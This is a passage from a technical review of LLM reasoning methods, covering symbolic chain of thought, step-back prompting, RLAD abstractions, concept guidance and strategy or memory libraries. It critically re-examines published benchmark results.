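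To teach this format, Hong and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write solutions to questions from 216 existing datasets. They discarded solutions with wrong answers and those in ordinary language whose steps were too similar. About 348,000 remained, half in ordinary language and half in code. They then fine-tuned several models on these and tested them on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 difficult tasks absent from the training data.

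With no examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B averaged 53.3% after this training and 43.6% after training on ordinary chains of thought. Almost all of the difference came from the 11 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and logical deduction, where the scores were 55.0% and 35.2%. On the 12 language tasks, they were 51.7% and 51.4%.

Unlike chain-of-abstraction, the format also helped strong models without training. With three examples in the prompt, GPT-4's score rose from 86.7% to 91.6%, again because of the algorithmic tasks. But part of this gain may come from the Python interpreter, because some of the new examples were Python programs, which the researchers ran to get the answer, while the ordinary examples were in words.

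Hong and colleagues tried to control for this in a smaller experiment on 10,000 training questions. Llama-3-8B scored 49.7% with their format and 39.7% with the older chain-of-thought data. It scored 46.5% when GPT-3.5-Turbo also wrote the ordinary chains of thought, again with a mixture of text and code. By this comparison, the format accounts for about 3 of the 10 points, and the new data and the use of code account for the rest. In another control, GPT-3.5-Turbo converted the structured solutions back into ordinary ones. Llama-3-8B scored 43.0% with these, which puts the format's share at about 7 points. With Mistral-7B, the format's share is about 4 of nearly 12 points in both controls. Hong and colleagues conclude that the format is the main cause of the improvement, but only one of these four comparisons supports that, and the other three suggest that it helps by a few points.

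### Symbols in the chain of thought, without a solver

A model can also write equations or logical notation in its chain of thought and work through them itself. This avoids programs that fail to run, but a calculation error can now make the answer wrong.

Leang, Gema and Cohen (2024), in *CoMAT*, have the model convert the whole problem into symbols first. In one example, a venue sells all 50,000 of its tickets for $6.5 million in total. VIP tickets cost $250 and regular ones $100, and the question is how many VIP tickets it sold. The model defines v and r as the numbers of each kind, and writes:

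v + r = 50,000

250v + 100r = 6,500,000

So far, the model has done the same work it would do for a solver. It then substitutes 50,000 − v for r and finds that v = 10,000.

The results for GPT-4o were mixed. Compared with ordinary chain of thought, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 71.4% on multiple-choice questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, but fell from 94.5% to 93.7% on GSM8K and from 84.3% to 83.5% on AQUA, a set of algebra questions. Leang and colleagues attribute such losses to extra complexity on problems the model already handles well. This cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o also lost 1.4 points on English-language olympiad problems, of which it solved only about 42% with chain of thought.

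A model may not need to translate the whole problem into symbols. *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions* (Ranaldi, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) asks the model to put only the relevant parts into symbols and leave the rest in words. GPT-4o improved on all seven test sets, including GSM8K, where it went from 94.5% to 96.5%. The paper reports an average gain of 8% over chain of thought, but the seven scores average 80.0% with the method and 76.2% without it, a gain of 3.8 points.

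Smaller models had trouble following the same instructions. Llama-3-8B fell from 80.4% to 77.2% on GSM8K with prompting alone. Fine-tuning it on solutions that GPT-4o had written in this style raised its score to 83.0%, slightly above the 82.6% it reached after training on ordinary chains of thought. Weaker models seem to need training to use the partly symbolic reasoning that strong models can use when prompted.

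### Keeping a record of known facts

For logical deduction, the most useful addition may be a running record of what the model has established. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, number every fact and rule in the question and show the model a few examples in a notation that resembles a program. The model keeps a list called KB, for "knowledge base", and each deduction refers to a fact in the list and the rule that applies to it:

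```
F(KB("Gary is rough"), Rule8) => "Gary is blue"
```

Rule 8 in this problem is that rough things are blue, so the model adds the fact that Gary is blue to the list and looks for another rule that applies. If Gary is rough and blue he is nice, if he is nice he is round, and if he is round he is red. The question was whether Gary is red, so the model finishes with a "Validate" line that compares the question with the list and returns "True". The model writes every line itself in one continuous answer, and no program runs F or Validate, although they look like functions.

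The table gives accuracy with ordinary chain of thought, followed by accuracy with the symbolic notation. None of the models had any additional training.

| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.8% → 68.7% | 74.0% → 89.0% | 58.0% → 59.3% | 56.9% → 55.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 78.7% | 95.8% → 97.2% | 72.7% → 77.3% | 66.7% → 65.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% → 77.0% | 97.2% → 97.8% | 81.7% → 86.3% | 74.0% → 65.2% |
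| GPT-4 | 67.4% → 77.1% | 91.0% → 100.0% | 73.3% → 86.3% | 67.7% → 74.5% |

The gains on ProofWriter are large, but the baseline was weak. Qwen3-8B scored higher there when it answered without reasoning (60.0%) than it did with chain of thought. The chain-of-thought figures for GPT-4 come from a different study, and this table's 91.0% on PrOntoQA is lower than the 98.8% that Pan and colleagues measured. Even so, the notation brought GPT-4 within 5 points of Logic-LM on the other three sets, without using a solver.

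Chain of thought often failed on ProofWriter because the model invented rules, repeated deductions or didn't stop. The list of known facts helps with repetition and stopping because it shows when a deduction adds nothing new. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the list from the notation, accuracy fell. Much of the improvement came on questions whose correct answer is "uncertain", which the models had often marked true or false.

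On FOLIO, three of the four models did worse with the notation. Nguyen and colleagues explain that ordinary chain of thought can draw on facts missing from the question, such as the fame of the tennis player Novak Djokovic, while the symbolic version uses only the rules it has. If so, some of the lost accuracy came from outside knowledge, which should not count in a strict test of deduction.

Replacing a rule with a label also has a drawback. To use Rule 14, the model has to connect the label with a sentence that may be far back in the text. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, strengthened this connection by adjusting the attention scores, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 79.7% to 82.5%. With a more compact notation and no adjustment, its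 accuracy fell to 74.0% on ProofWriter and from 88.0% to 74.7% on LogicalDeduction. Two other models also did worse with the compact notation on both datasets.

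## The case for recalling a general principle first

Placeholders and symbolic notation organise information already in the question. Many questions also depend on facts they don't state, such as a law of physics or the dates of someone's career. A model may have learned these facts in training and still not use them when it goes straight to the details. Step-back prompting has the model write down the general knowledge first, so that it can use it when answering the specific question.

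Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with a physics question. If the temperature of an ideal gas doubles and its volume grows by a factor of 8, what happens to the pressure? The model's first task is only to name the principles involved. It gives the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T the temperature. A second prompt then contains the question, the law and an instruction to solve the problem by following it. Since P = nRT/V, the new pressure is

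nR(2T) / 8V = (2/8) × nRT/V = P/4

so the pressure falls to a quarter of its old value.

In the other example, the question is which school Estella Leopold attended between August and November 1954. The model first generates a broader question about her education history. With a dated list of her schools, it only has to find the entry that covers those months.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the broader question is usually much easier. It is also more widely useful, because the model can use a history of Steve Jobs's employment to answer who employed him in 1990 and in 2000. They contrast this with decomposition, which would split the question about 1990 into smaller ones, such as whether he had an employer that year and who it was.

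### Results in physics and chemistry

The 2023 study tested GPT-4, Llama2-70B and Google's PaLM-2L. Its science questions, 151 in high-school physics and 203 in high-school chemistry, came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The step-back prompts contained one worked example. Adding more examples made no difference to PaLM-2L's physics score, so one example seems to be enough to show a model how to state principles, without the special training that some later methods use to produce abstractions.

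| Model and subject | Question alone | Chain of thought | Chain of thought, one worked example | Step-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2L, physics | 66.4% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 73.2% |
| PaLM-2L, chemistry | 70.9% | 75.3% | 76.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4, physics | 69.4% | 82.9% | 79.3% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4, chemistry | 80.9% | 85.3% | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Llama2-70B, physics | 51.9% | 59.3% | 59.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama2-70B, chemistry | 55.7% | 64.1% | 68.1% | 66.7% |

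The evidence for step-back prompting comes mainly from PaLM-2L. The method raised the model's accuracy by about 7 points in physics and 11 in chemistry, and most of that gain remains when compared with chain of thought. Chain of thought did not improve PaLM-2L's accuracy in physics.

Step-back prompting also raised GPT-4's score well above what it got from the question alone, but simply telling it to think step by step raised the score nearly as much. Step-back led by 1.6 points in physics, or two or three questions, and by 0.3 points in chemistry, or less than one question. The scores varied by about that much between runs. PaLM-2L marked the answers and agreed with a human marker 97% to 99% of the time, so a difference this small could come from the marking alone.

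Chain of thought with a worked example is arguably the fairer baseline, since the step-back prompts had one too. Compared with that baseline, step-back's lead on GPT-4 grows to 5.2 points in physics and 2.8 in chemistry. The lead grows because the example made GPT-4's chain of thought worse, an early sign that worked examples do less for stronger models. Anyone choosing a prompt for GPT-4 would therefore have compared step-back with chain of thought without the example.

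On GSM8K, step-back helped PaLM-2L no more than simpler prompts did. The model scored 75.8% with the question alone, 84.3% with step-back, 84.4% with chain of thought and 84.5% with one ordinary worked example, according to the paper's appendix. Zheng and colleagues suggest that principles such as addition and subtraction are too simple to be worth recalling first. Their prompt for these problems also differs little from chain of thought, since it has the model label each step "Addition" or "Subtraction" and then carry it out, all in one answer.

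### Errors before and after the principle

Zheng and colleagues compared PaLM-2L's physics answers with and without step-back. They report that the method corrected 20.5% of the baseline's errors and introduced 11.9% new ones. These percentages match 31 and 18 of the 151 questions, so they are evidently shares of the whole test, not of the errors. PaLM-2L got about 51 questions wrong without step-back, so the method corrected roughly three fifths of its wrong answers and changed nearly a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones.

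Two of the paper's successes cast some doubt on what the principle contributed, because the direct answers also stated the relevant principle. When PaLM-2L answered the gas question directly, it chose a fall by a factor of 16, apparently because it multiplied 2 by 8, and quoted the ideal gas law only afterwards. In another question, a liquid flows at 18 metres per second where a pipe is 2 cm wide, and the task is to find its speed where the pipe is 3 cm wide. The direct answer began with 12 metres per second, then correctly explained that the speed is inversely proportional to the square of the diameter, but gave 18 × (2/3)² as 12 instead of 8.

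In both cases the model had learned the principle but gave its answer too early. Step-back may have helped simply by making it write something useful before the answer, as chain of thought does. That can't be the whole explanation, because chain of thought did not raise PaLM-2L's physics score. Still, these examples are poor evidence that the model had failed to recall the relevant law.

The remaining errors were mostly mistakes in reasoning or mathematics, and over 90% of them came after the model had recalled the principle. In one question, a student drops an alarm from a third-floor window and measures its pitch as it falls. The model correctly recalled the Doppler effect, by which a sound seems higher when its source approaches and lower when it recedes. It then wrongly stated that the falling alarm was getting closer to the student, and so concluded the pitch would rise.

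Faulty principles were much rarer. In one example, the task was to identify which charges two spheres could have after touching, if they started with +5e and −6e, where e is the basic unit of charge. The model recalled that the total charge stays the same but not that charge comes in whole multiples of e, so it accepted +1.5e and −2.5e as a possible answer.

A method that improves only the principle can therefore add little. A model that can name the right law when asked will often apply it unprompted, which may be why GPT-4 gained so little over chain of thought.

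### Better reasoning or better retrieval

The study's largest gain was on TimeQA, a set of questions about who held a post, played for a team or attended a school at a given time. PaLM-2L could use *retrieval*, in which a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The table shows its accuracy on TimeQA and three other sets of factual questions.

| Questions | Question alone | Chain of thought | Retrieval | Step-back | Step-back and retrieval |
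|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA | 41.5% | 40.8% | 57.4% | 66.0% | 68.7% |
| SituatedQA | 54.3% | 56.4% | 59.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| MuSiQue | 35.5% | 38.7% | 39.6% | 42.6% | 42.8% |
| StrategyQA | 82.8% | 83.6% | 84.2% | 82.7% | 86.4% |

On TimeQA, step-back raised accuracy with retrieval from 57.4% to 68.7%. A likely reason is that "Estella Leopold's education history" is a better search query than a question about four months of 1954. A biography may give her years at each school without mentioning August or November. The gain was larger on the questions TimeQA classes as hard (46.8% to 62.3%) than on the easy ones (67.8% to 75.2%).

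This benefit is real, but it differs from the one claimed in physics. The ideal gas law is supposed to guide the model's reasoning, whereas the question about Leopold's education supplies facts the model may never have had. Song and Zheng (2024), in *A Survey of Query Optimization in Large Language Models*, classify step-back as rewriting a search query at a more general level. They recommend such rewriting mainly for questions that need inference from several sources.

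The comparison also gives step-back an advantage unrelated to abstraction. When step-back was combined with retrieval, the final prompt included passages found with both the original question and the broader one. Retrieval alone supplied only passages found with the original question. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more passages, and a fair test would have given ordinary retrieval an equal number.

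The 66.0% for step-back by itself is harder to interpret. If the model had no documents, the broader question must have helped it recall facts from its training, adding 24.5 points. But the paper says that for these questions the system uses the step-back question to search for documents, so this version may have used some. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require some planning about which facts matter, step-back without retrieval made almost no difference (82.7% against 82.8%). With retrieval it added 2.2 points, or about five more correct answers out of 229.

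MuSiQue, whose questions chain several facts together, does not isolate the effect of abstraction either. One question is when the region containing Hertfordshire was created, and the sample step-back question is which region contains Hertfordshire. This is the first half of the original question, so it counts as decomposition by the paper's definition. The same is true of four of the five sample questions for this set.

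Zheng and colleagues point out that a model doesn't need to step back to a general principle for some questions. "Who was president of the United States in 2000?" is easy to answer directly, and the speed of light is a basic fact with no more general principle behind it.

### Later tests

Few published studies have tested step-back prompting on models released in 2025 or 2026. It appears mostly as a baseline in papers that propose a different method, so the researchers had little reason to tune it.

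*PMPO* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on rewriting prompts automatically, compared step-back prompting with chain of thought on Qwen2.5-14B, a model from 2024. Step-back averaged 77.3% on BIG-Bench Hard and chain of thought 75.2%, but the difference varied widely by task. Step-back was 14 points better at ordering adjectives correctly and nearly 14 points worse at working out what a pronoun refers to. It scored 92.5% on GSM8K, against 90.7% for chain of thought, and 81.1% on the algebra questions of AQUA, against 84.3%.

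The same comparison included a prompt that has the model rephrase the question before answering, without making it more general. This prompt scored 93.2% on GSM8K and 84.3% on AQUA, better than step-back on both. On BIG-Bench Hard it scored 74.7%, worse than step-back. For the mathematics problems at least, rephrasing the question seems to have helped as much as generalising it.

Step-back had mixed results with a newer model, Mistral Small 3.1 from 2025, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *RAISE* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 42.4% for chain of thought and 44.4% for step-back. With retrieval, chain of thought rose to 46.0%, but step-back scored 43.4%. The percentages fit a test of 198 questions, which would mean that step-back answered four more questions correctly than chain of thought without retrieval and five fewer with it. In this study, the system first split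 each question into parts and used step-back to write a search query for each part.

This is the reverse of the TimeQA result, possibly because the questions are of a different kind. A search for someone's education history finds a list that contains the answer, while a search for a general principle of chemistry may find a passage that is on the right topic but doesn't help with the problem. Oh and colleagues report that ordinary retrieval often returned vague or unrelated passages. Their method, which uses queries that describe the reasoning each part of the problem needs, scored 51.0%.

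They also tested Llama-3.1-8B, without retrieval, on other science questions. Step-back raised its accuracy from 51.9% to 56.5% in biology, but lowered it from 25.4% to 22.7% on one set of chemistry questions and from 49.5% to 43.0% on another. Oh and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the background knowledge such methods require and may make up steps to fill the gap.

None of these tests used a reasoning model. The closest evidence comes from Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, who compared eight prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. They did not test step-back, but they did test Self-Generate, in which the model writes a background document about the question and then answers with that document in context. Across four open-weight configurations with reasoning switched on, Self-Generate lowered average accuracy from 70.8% to 67.9%. No other technique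 changed it by more than about half a percentage point. Step-back might do less harm, because a principle is shorter and more focused than a background document, but the result gives no reason to expect a gain.

Another test is to give a reasoning model the principle, which removes the risk that it will recall the wrong one. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PhySense*, wrote 380 physics problems that are laborious unless the solver spots the right principle, which makes them easy. In one, a charged square plate lies flat and centred on the origin, and the task is to pick out the points where the electric field is equally strong in the x and y directions. By symmetry, these are the listed points with x = y. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up a pair of double integrals and got the answer wrong.

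Hints about the relevant principle barely helped on average. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 8.9% to 11.6%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking from 28.4% to 29.5%, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 35.3% to 35.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may already be able to identify when a principle applies and mainly make errors when applying it, which is consistent with the errors PaLM-2L made in 2023.

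Hints changed scores more on some kinds of problem than they did on average. With hints, o4-mini-high rose from 15% to 50% on problems about chains of quantum particles called fermions, and fell from 65% to 40% on problems about electric fields in three dimensions. Each kind had only about 20 problems, so some of this is probably chance. Some hints were also vague. One was to consider the symmetries of the system, without naming any, and o4-mini-high again missed time-reversal symmetry. That hint is much less specific than PV = nRT, and a precise statement of the principle might have helped more.

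## The case for proposing or reusing solution strategies

A principle such as PV = nRT nearly determines how to answer a textbook question. But in competition mathematics, someone can know every relevant theorem and still not see which approach will work. A model that reasons directly often picks one approach early and keeps building on it. It could instead write down several strategies, or look some up, before working through any of them.

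An example with invented numbers shows why listing approaches first might help. Suppose a model tries the right approach once in 1,000 attempts, and that approach succeeds 20% of the time. Its chance of at least one right answer in 128 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0002)^128, or about 2.5%. Now suppose it first lists ten approaches, one of which is right, and makes at least 12 attempts with each. The attempts with the right approach alone give it a chance of 1 − 0.8^12, or about 93%.

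Dividing the attempts among strategies can also lower the chance of success. Suppose the model always picks the right approach but makes a mistake in carrying it out 99% of the time. Then 128 attempts with that approach give a 72% chance of at least one correct solution, and 12 attempts give only 11%. Proposing strategies should therefore help when the model misses the right approach, and hurt when it already picks that approach but makes mistakes in carrying it out.

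### How RLAD trains a model to propose strategies

*RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *reasoning abstraction* for a short text of useful procedures or facts, written for a particular problem and given to the model that solves it. An abstraction might describe a technique, state a lemma or warn of a common mistake. Step-back prompting also puts general knowledge before the solution, but it relies on a prompt, whereas RLAD trains one model to write abstractions and another to use them.

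In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The abstraction is a suggestion to describe each divisor by the exponents of its prime factors. Since 2025 = 3^4 × 5^2, the set needs at least one divisor containing 3^4 and at least one containing 5^2. The model still has to do the counting. There are 2^15 possible sets, of which 2^12 have no divisor containing 3^4, 2^10 have none containing 5^2, and 2^8 have neither kind. That leaves 32,768 − 4,096 − 1,024 + 256 = 27,904 sets, so the probability is 109/128.

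To produce the first abstractions, Qu and colleagues had Qwen3 models attempt each training problem several times. OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger reasoning model, then summarised what was useful in the attempts. To check that an abstraction did not give away the answer, the researchers gave it to a model without the problem and confirmed that none of 16 tries produced the right answer. This check catches an abstraction that contains the answer, but it would probably miss one that gives away the decisive step, because a model cannot use that step without seeing the problem.

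The researchers kept the abstractions that raised a weaker model's success rate and fine-tuned a generator on them. They then used reinforcement learning to improve both the generator and the solver model, Qwen3-1.7B, which is a small language model and not a solver program. The generator's reward for an abstraction *z* on a problem *x* is

r(x, z) = E[Acc(y, y\*)]

where *y* is a solution that the solver model writes after seeing *x* and *z*, *y\** is the correct answer, and Acc is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. E means the average over the solutions the model might write. In words, the reward is the solver model's success rate with that abstraction. If six of eight sampled solutions are right, the estimated reward is 0.75.

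The generator can score high on this reward by solving the problem itself and passing on its solution, so the researchers instruct it not to and have another model check for answers. The reward also gives no guidance if the solver model always succeeds or always fails, because every abstraction then gets the same score.

The solver model might also learn to ignore the abstractions. To discourage this, the researchers mixed in problems without abstractions and gave no reward for solving them. They also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour. The model could therefore raise its reward only by doing better on problems that came with abstractions.

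### What RLAD gained

The table compares RLAD with DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a model on the same problems without abstractions. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, and DeepScaleR Hard is a set of difficult problems held out from training. The "with abstractions" results are averages over four abstractions for each problem.

| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025 | DeepScaleR Hard | AMC 2023 |
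|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no abstractions | 33.8% | 20.2% | 86.4% |
| Original, with abstractions | 36.3% | 22.1% | 78.0% |
| DAPO, no abstractions | 37.9% | 21.7% | 86.4% |
| DAPO, with abstractions | 34.9% | 21.9% | 82.0% |
| RLAD, no abstractions | 38.0% | 23.5% | 87.3% |
| RLAD, with abstractions | 42.5% | 24.8% | 88.4% |
| RLAD, best of the four abstractions | 48.3% | 35.5% | 91.7% |

The paper claims an average improvement of 44% over DAPO on AIME 2025, but its own figures do not support this. Accuracy rose from 37.9% to 42.5%, a gain of 4.5 percentage points, or 12% in relative terms. This amounts to between one and two more correct answers on the usual set of 30 AIME problems. Even the best of the four abstractions gives a relative gain of only 27%, and a user would have to know in advance which one was best. The closest match to the claim is the 43% relative rise from the original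 model's score to RLAD's best-of-four score, which is not a comparison with DAPO.

The order of the training problems also matters. RLAD trained on easy problems before medium ones. Without this ordering, it scored 37.5% on AIME with abstractions, slightly below DAPO. The 4.5-point gain is therefore good evidence for abstractions only if DAPO was also trained on easy problems first.

Two other results are more encouraging. Abstractions from the trained generator raised o4-mini's accuracy on a single attempt from 80.4% to 85.8%, so even a strong reasoning model could benefit from a weaker model's suggestions. Qu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on 90 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, which show a few pairs of coloured grids and ask for the rule that turns one into the other. Abstractions raised its accuracy from 14.0% to 18.0% with one attempt, and from 24.7% to 33.2% with sixteen attempts,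 where any right answer counts. Four attempts with abstractions solved 26.5% of the puzzles, more than sixteen attempts without them.

### More abstractions or more solutions

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can use it to generate more abstractions or more solutions. On AIME 2025, Qu and colleagues had the DAPO model write 256 solutions to each problem and RLAD write 16 solutions for each of 16 abstractions. At least one solution was right for 65% of problems with DAPO and 71% with RLAD. With 65,536 solutions in each case, the figures were 82% and 87%. Since the two models were almost equally accurate without abstractions, the difference probably comes from the abstractions rather than better training.

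The paper also plots results as more of the budget goes to abstractions, and finds that this helps, particularly when the budget is large. Some of these plots don't count the first few solutions for each abstraction, on the grounds that they only correct small local errors. This favours using many abstractions. If eight solutions per abstraction are left out, a budget of 64 allows 72 solutions from one abstraction, or 576 from 64 abstractions. The same pattern appears when every solution counts, which is the fairer test.

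### When proposing strategies does not help

Qu and colleagues paired several abstraction generators and solver models on GSM8K and on GSMPlus, which contains altered GSM8K questions. Before training, most pairings gained nothing from the abstractions. Only long, detailed abstractions from o4-mini improved results consistently, and only when the solver followed instructions well enough to use them. The researchers conclude that models are not naturally able to write useful abstractions or to use them.

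One reason may be that some of the short abstractions in the paper's appendix give little help. In one problem, a train 125 metres long takes 10 seconds to pass a man running in the same direction at 15 km/h, and the hint is to think about the difference between the two speeds. A model that can solve the problem would almost certainly do this anyway, and the hint doesn't help with the calculation (125 metres in 10 seconds is 45 km/h, so the train is travelling at 60 km/h). The advice to "consider the symmetries" in a physics problem has the same weakness.

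Abstractions can also lower accuracy. On AMC 2023, they cut the original model's score from 86.4% to 78.0%. They also lowered the DAPO model's score on AIME by 3 points, although that model had just been trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. Simply prompting a small model with strategies may therefore make its answers worse.

Combining the two roles in one model also caused problems. Qu and colleagues found that the model quickly lost its ability to propose abstractions. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) used a single-model version of RLAD as a baseline for training a coding agent, and it did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. That is not a fair test of the two-model version, but it suggests that the method is easy to get wrong.

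Their own method also has the model state a strategy before it acts. The model chooses the strategy with more randomness than the rest of its output, and during training it sees strategies that failed earlier and has to propose a different one. On coding problems, this reached a success rate of 73%, compared with 64% for the best baseline. The original model had solved only 69% of the problems at least once in 2,048 attempts, so the trained model solved some that the original never had. Telling the model to state a strategy probably would not have achieved this without the measures that kept the strategies varied.

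### Ten ideas and a stronger baseline

Repeated attempts at a problem vary because the model chooses each token partly at random. With too little randomness, the attempts are nearly the same, and any method that adds variety looks good by comparison. Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* that this explained the success of GuidedSampling, an earlier method in which one model proposes concepts and another uses them. They tested 25 pairings of Qwen2.5 models on competition problems. When they allowed more randomness both with and without concepts, concepts made results slightly worse in 24 of the 25 pairings.

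GuidedSampling usually produced only about one concept per problem, which gave the second model little choice. Labiad and colleagues instead asked for a list of up to ten different concepts. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write concepts for a 32-billion-parameter model, which they left unchanged. As in RLAD, the reward depended on how often the larger model succeeded. The version that worked best rewarded each list according to the success rate of its best concept.

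The main test used 1,000 problems that the larger model had failed 128 times in a row. The model then made another 128 attempts at each problem, and the table shows the share of problems it answered correctly at least once.

| What the larger model received with the problem | Solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.0% |
| Ten general hints, such as to break the problem into parts | 22.6% |
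| Concepts that the trained model wrote for another problem | 23.9% |
| Concepts from the 7-billion-parameter model before training | 28.9% |
| Concepts from the 32-billion-parameter model itself | 33.8% |
| Concepts from the trained 7-billion-parameter model | 39.2% |

This is the best evidence that the content of a strategy matters. Concepts from the wrong problem helped by about 5 points, roughly as much as general hints did, so a small part of the gain comes from changing the prompt at all. The other 15 points come from concepts that suit the problem. Leaked answers can explain little of that gain, since only 0.44% of concepts contained the answer.

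With the total fixed at 128 attempts, using ten concepts instead of one also raised the share of problems solved from 22.7% to 39.8%, while accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed. One would expect this if the larger model lacked a good approach and each new concept gave it another chance of finding one.

The concepts also raised the score of Llama-3.3-70B, which was not used in the training, from 26.2% to 34.3% on the same problems, but by only 1.5 points on a second set of hard problems.

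These gains are mainly useful to someone who can check the answers. On a single attempt, the best concepts raised the larger model's accuracy from 0.2% to 2.2%, so nearly every answer was still wrong. A programmer with tests could find the one good answer in 128, and so could a researcher who wants correct solutions for training.

### Storing strategies for later problems

RLAD uses its abstractions for one problem and then discards them. A system with a library of strategies could avoid rediscovering them if it wrote entries general enough to reuse and found the right one later.

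*Buffer of Thoughts* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of strategy reuse. After solving a problem, a model writes a template that gives the type of problem, the general steps and a form for the answer. Given a new problem, the model first extracts the main variables and constraints. The system then compares this summary with the description of each template, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. If the best match exceeds a threshold, usually between 0.5 and 0.7, the model follows that template. Otherwise it uses one of three general templates.

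The system adds a new template to the library only if its similarity to every existing template is below the same threshold. This prevents duplicates but does not test whether the solution behind a template was right.

The largest gain was on the Game of 24, where the solver combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 solved 11.0% of these problems by chain of thought and 82.4% with the library. Much of this gain comes from code. The template is a program that tries all the combinations, and GPT-4 scored 64.0% when it wrote programs without a library, in the style of PAL. One template fits every problem in the game, so a high score is little evidence of an ability to choose among many strategies. On school mathematics in several languages, where the problems vary more, the gain over chain of thought was 3.7 points.

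*ReasonFlux* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) built a more structured library of about 500 templates, which Google's Gemini 2.0 summarised from mathematics problems. Each template has a name, tags, a description, the types of problem it suits, the steps to follow and worked examples. One template is to substitute x = R sin θ when a problem contains √(R² − x²). For example, this turns x + √(1 − x²) into sin θ + cos θ, which has a maximum of √2.

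Hard problems often need several techniques, so one model plans a sequence of templates, looks them up in a library by name and tag, and changes the plan if an intermediate result looks wrong. A second model carries out each step. This system solved 56.7% of the problems on AIME 2024, while the model it was built from, Qwen2.5-32B, solved 16.5%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the library, because the planning model also had extra training and the two models exchanged several rounds of messages.

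In another experiment, researchers chose the matching template in advance for each of a set of new problems and gave it to several models. The problems were variants of the library's examples, written by o1-preview. Accuracy rose by 22 to 28 points. The templates clearly help when they fit, but this experiment did not test whether the system could find the right one.

### Finding the right entry, or the wrong one

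A general note fits more problems than a detailed one and is easier to match with a new problem, but it gives less help with each. *ArcMemo* (Ho, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports a small trial on ten ARC-AGI puzzles in which the most detailed notes helped a model solve four, and the number generally fell as the notes became more general.

The paper's best system is designed to have both by storing concepts that resemble functions in a program. An entry for sorting objects, for example, leaves the sorting criterion open and includes the kind of input it takes and when it is likely to be relevant. The model that writes entries can see the existing ones, so it can revise them instead of adding near-copies. A reasoning model then reads the list and selects entries for each new puzzle.

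With two attempts per puzzle, this raised o4-mini's score on 100 puzzles from 55.2% to 59.3%. That gain is not much larger than the variation between runs without a library, which was about 3 points. The gain shrank to 1.8 points when the model could test its programs on the example grids and retry twice, presumably because the model rediscovered some of the stored ideas. When the prompt contained the whole library rather than a selection from it, the score without retries was 55.2%, the same as with no library.

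In an early test with a different model, Ho and colleagues selected library entries by embedding similarity, much as *Buffer of Thoughts* does, and the score fell from 26% with no library to 22%. Most of the retrieved concepts were irrelevant and had matched because of shared words, and a few vague ones kept coming up.

A wrong entry can do far more damage to an agent that acts on it. *STRATA* (2026) reports that an agent with no memory solved tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, that involve finding a living thing. An agent with a memory of past procedures retrieved one for a similar task with the opposite goal, followed it exactly, and scored −100 with one language model and −80 with another. Adding links that mark such procedures as opposites raised the average ScienceWorld score of the paper's own system from 78.7 to as much as 96.7.

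*STRATA* concludes from this that detailed procedures are both effective to transfer and dangerous because an agent can carry them out directly. *ReasoningBank* (2025) draws strategies from both successes and failures, and *STRATA* describes its more abstract entries as safer but weaker.

Memories from earlier tasks can mislead coding agents. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined cases where an agent succeeded without memories but failed with them. Some memories resembled the new task only on the surface and led the agent to false assumptions. Others led it to run superficial checks that made it too confident in its work, or to follow good practices that conflicted with the task's requirements.

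### Rewriting stored lessons

Libraries can also get worse as they grow. Many systems have a model rewrite the stored lessons after each new batch of experience. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using 19 ARC-AGI problems that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. They gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. Its accuracy stayed at 100% when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once.

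More capable agents had the same trouble. In a longer test, a coding agent could freely inspect, revise and delete its memories. The table shows its accuracy with four language models.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

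All four improved at first, three of them by a lot, so the lessons contained something useful. Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to three kinds of mistake. The models combined lessons from unrelated problems, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applies, and, when the problems were all alike, wrote lessons that fitted only those examples.

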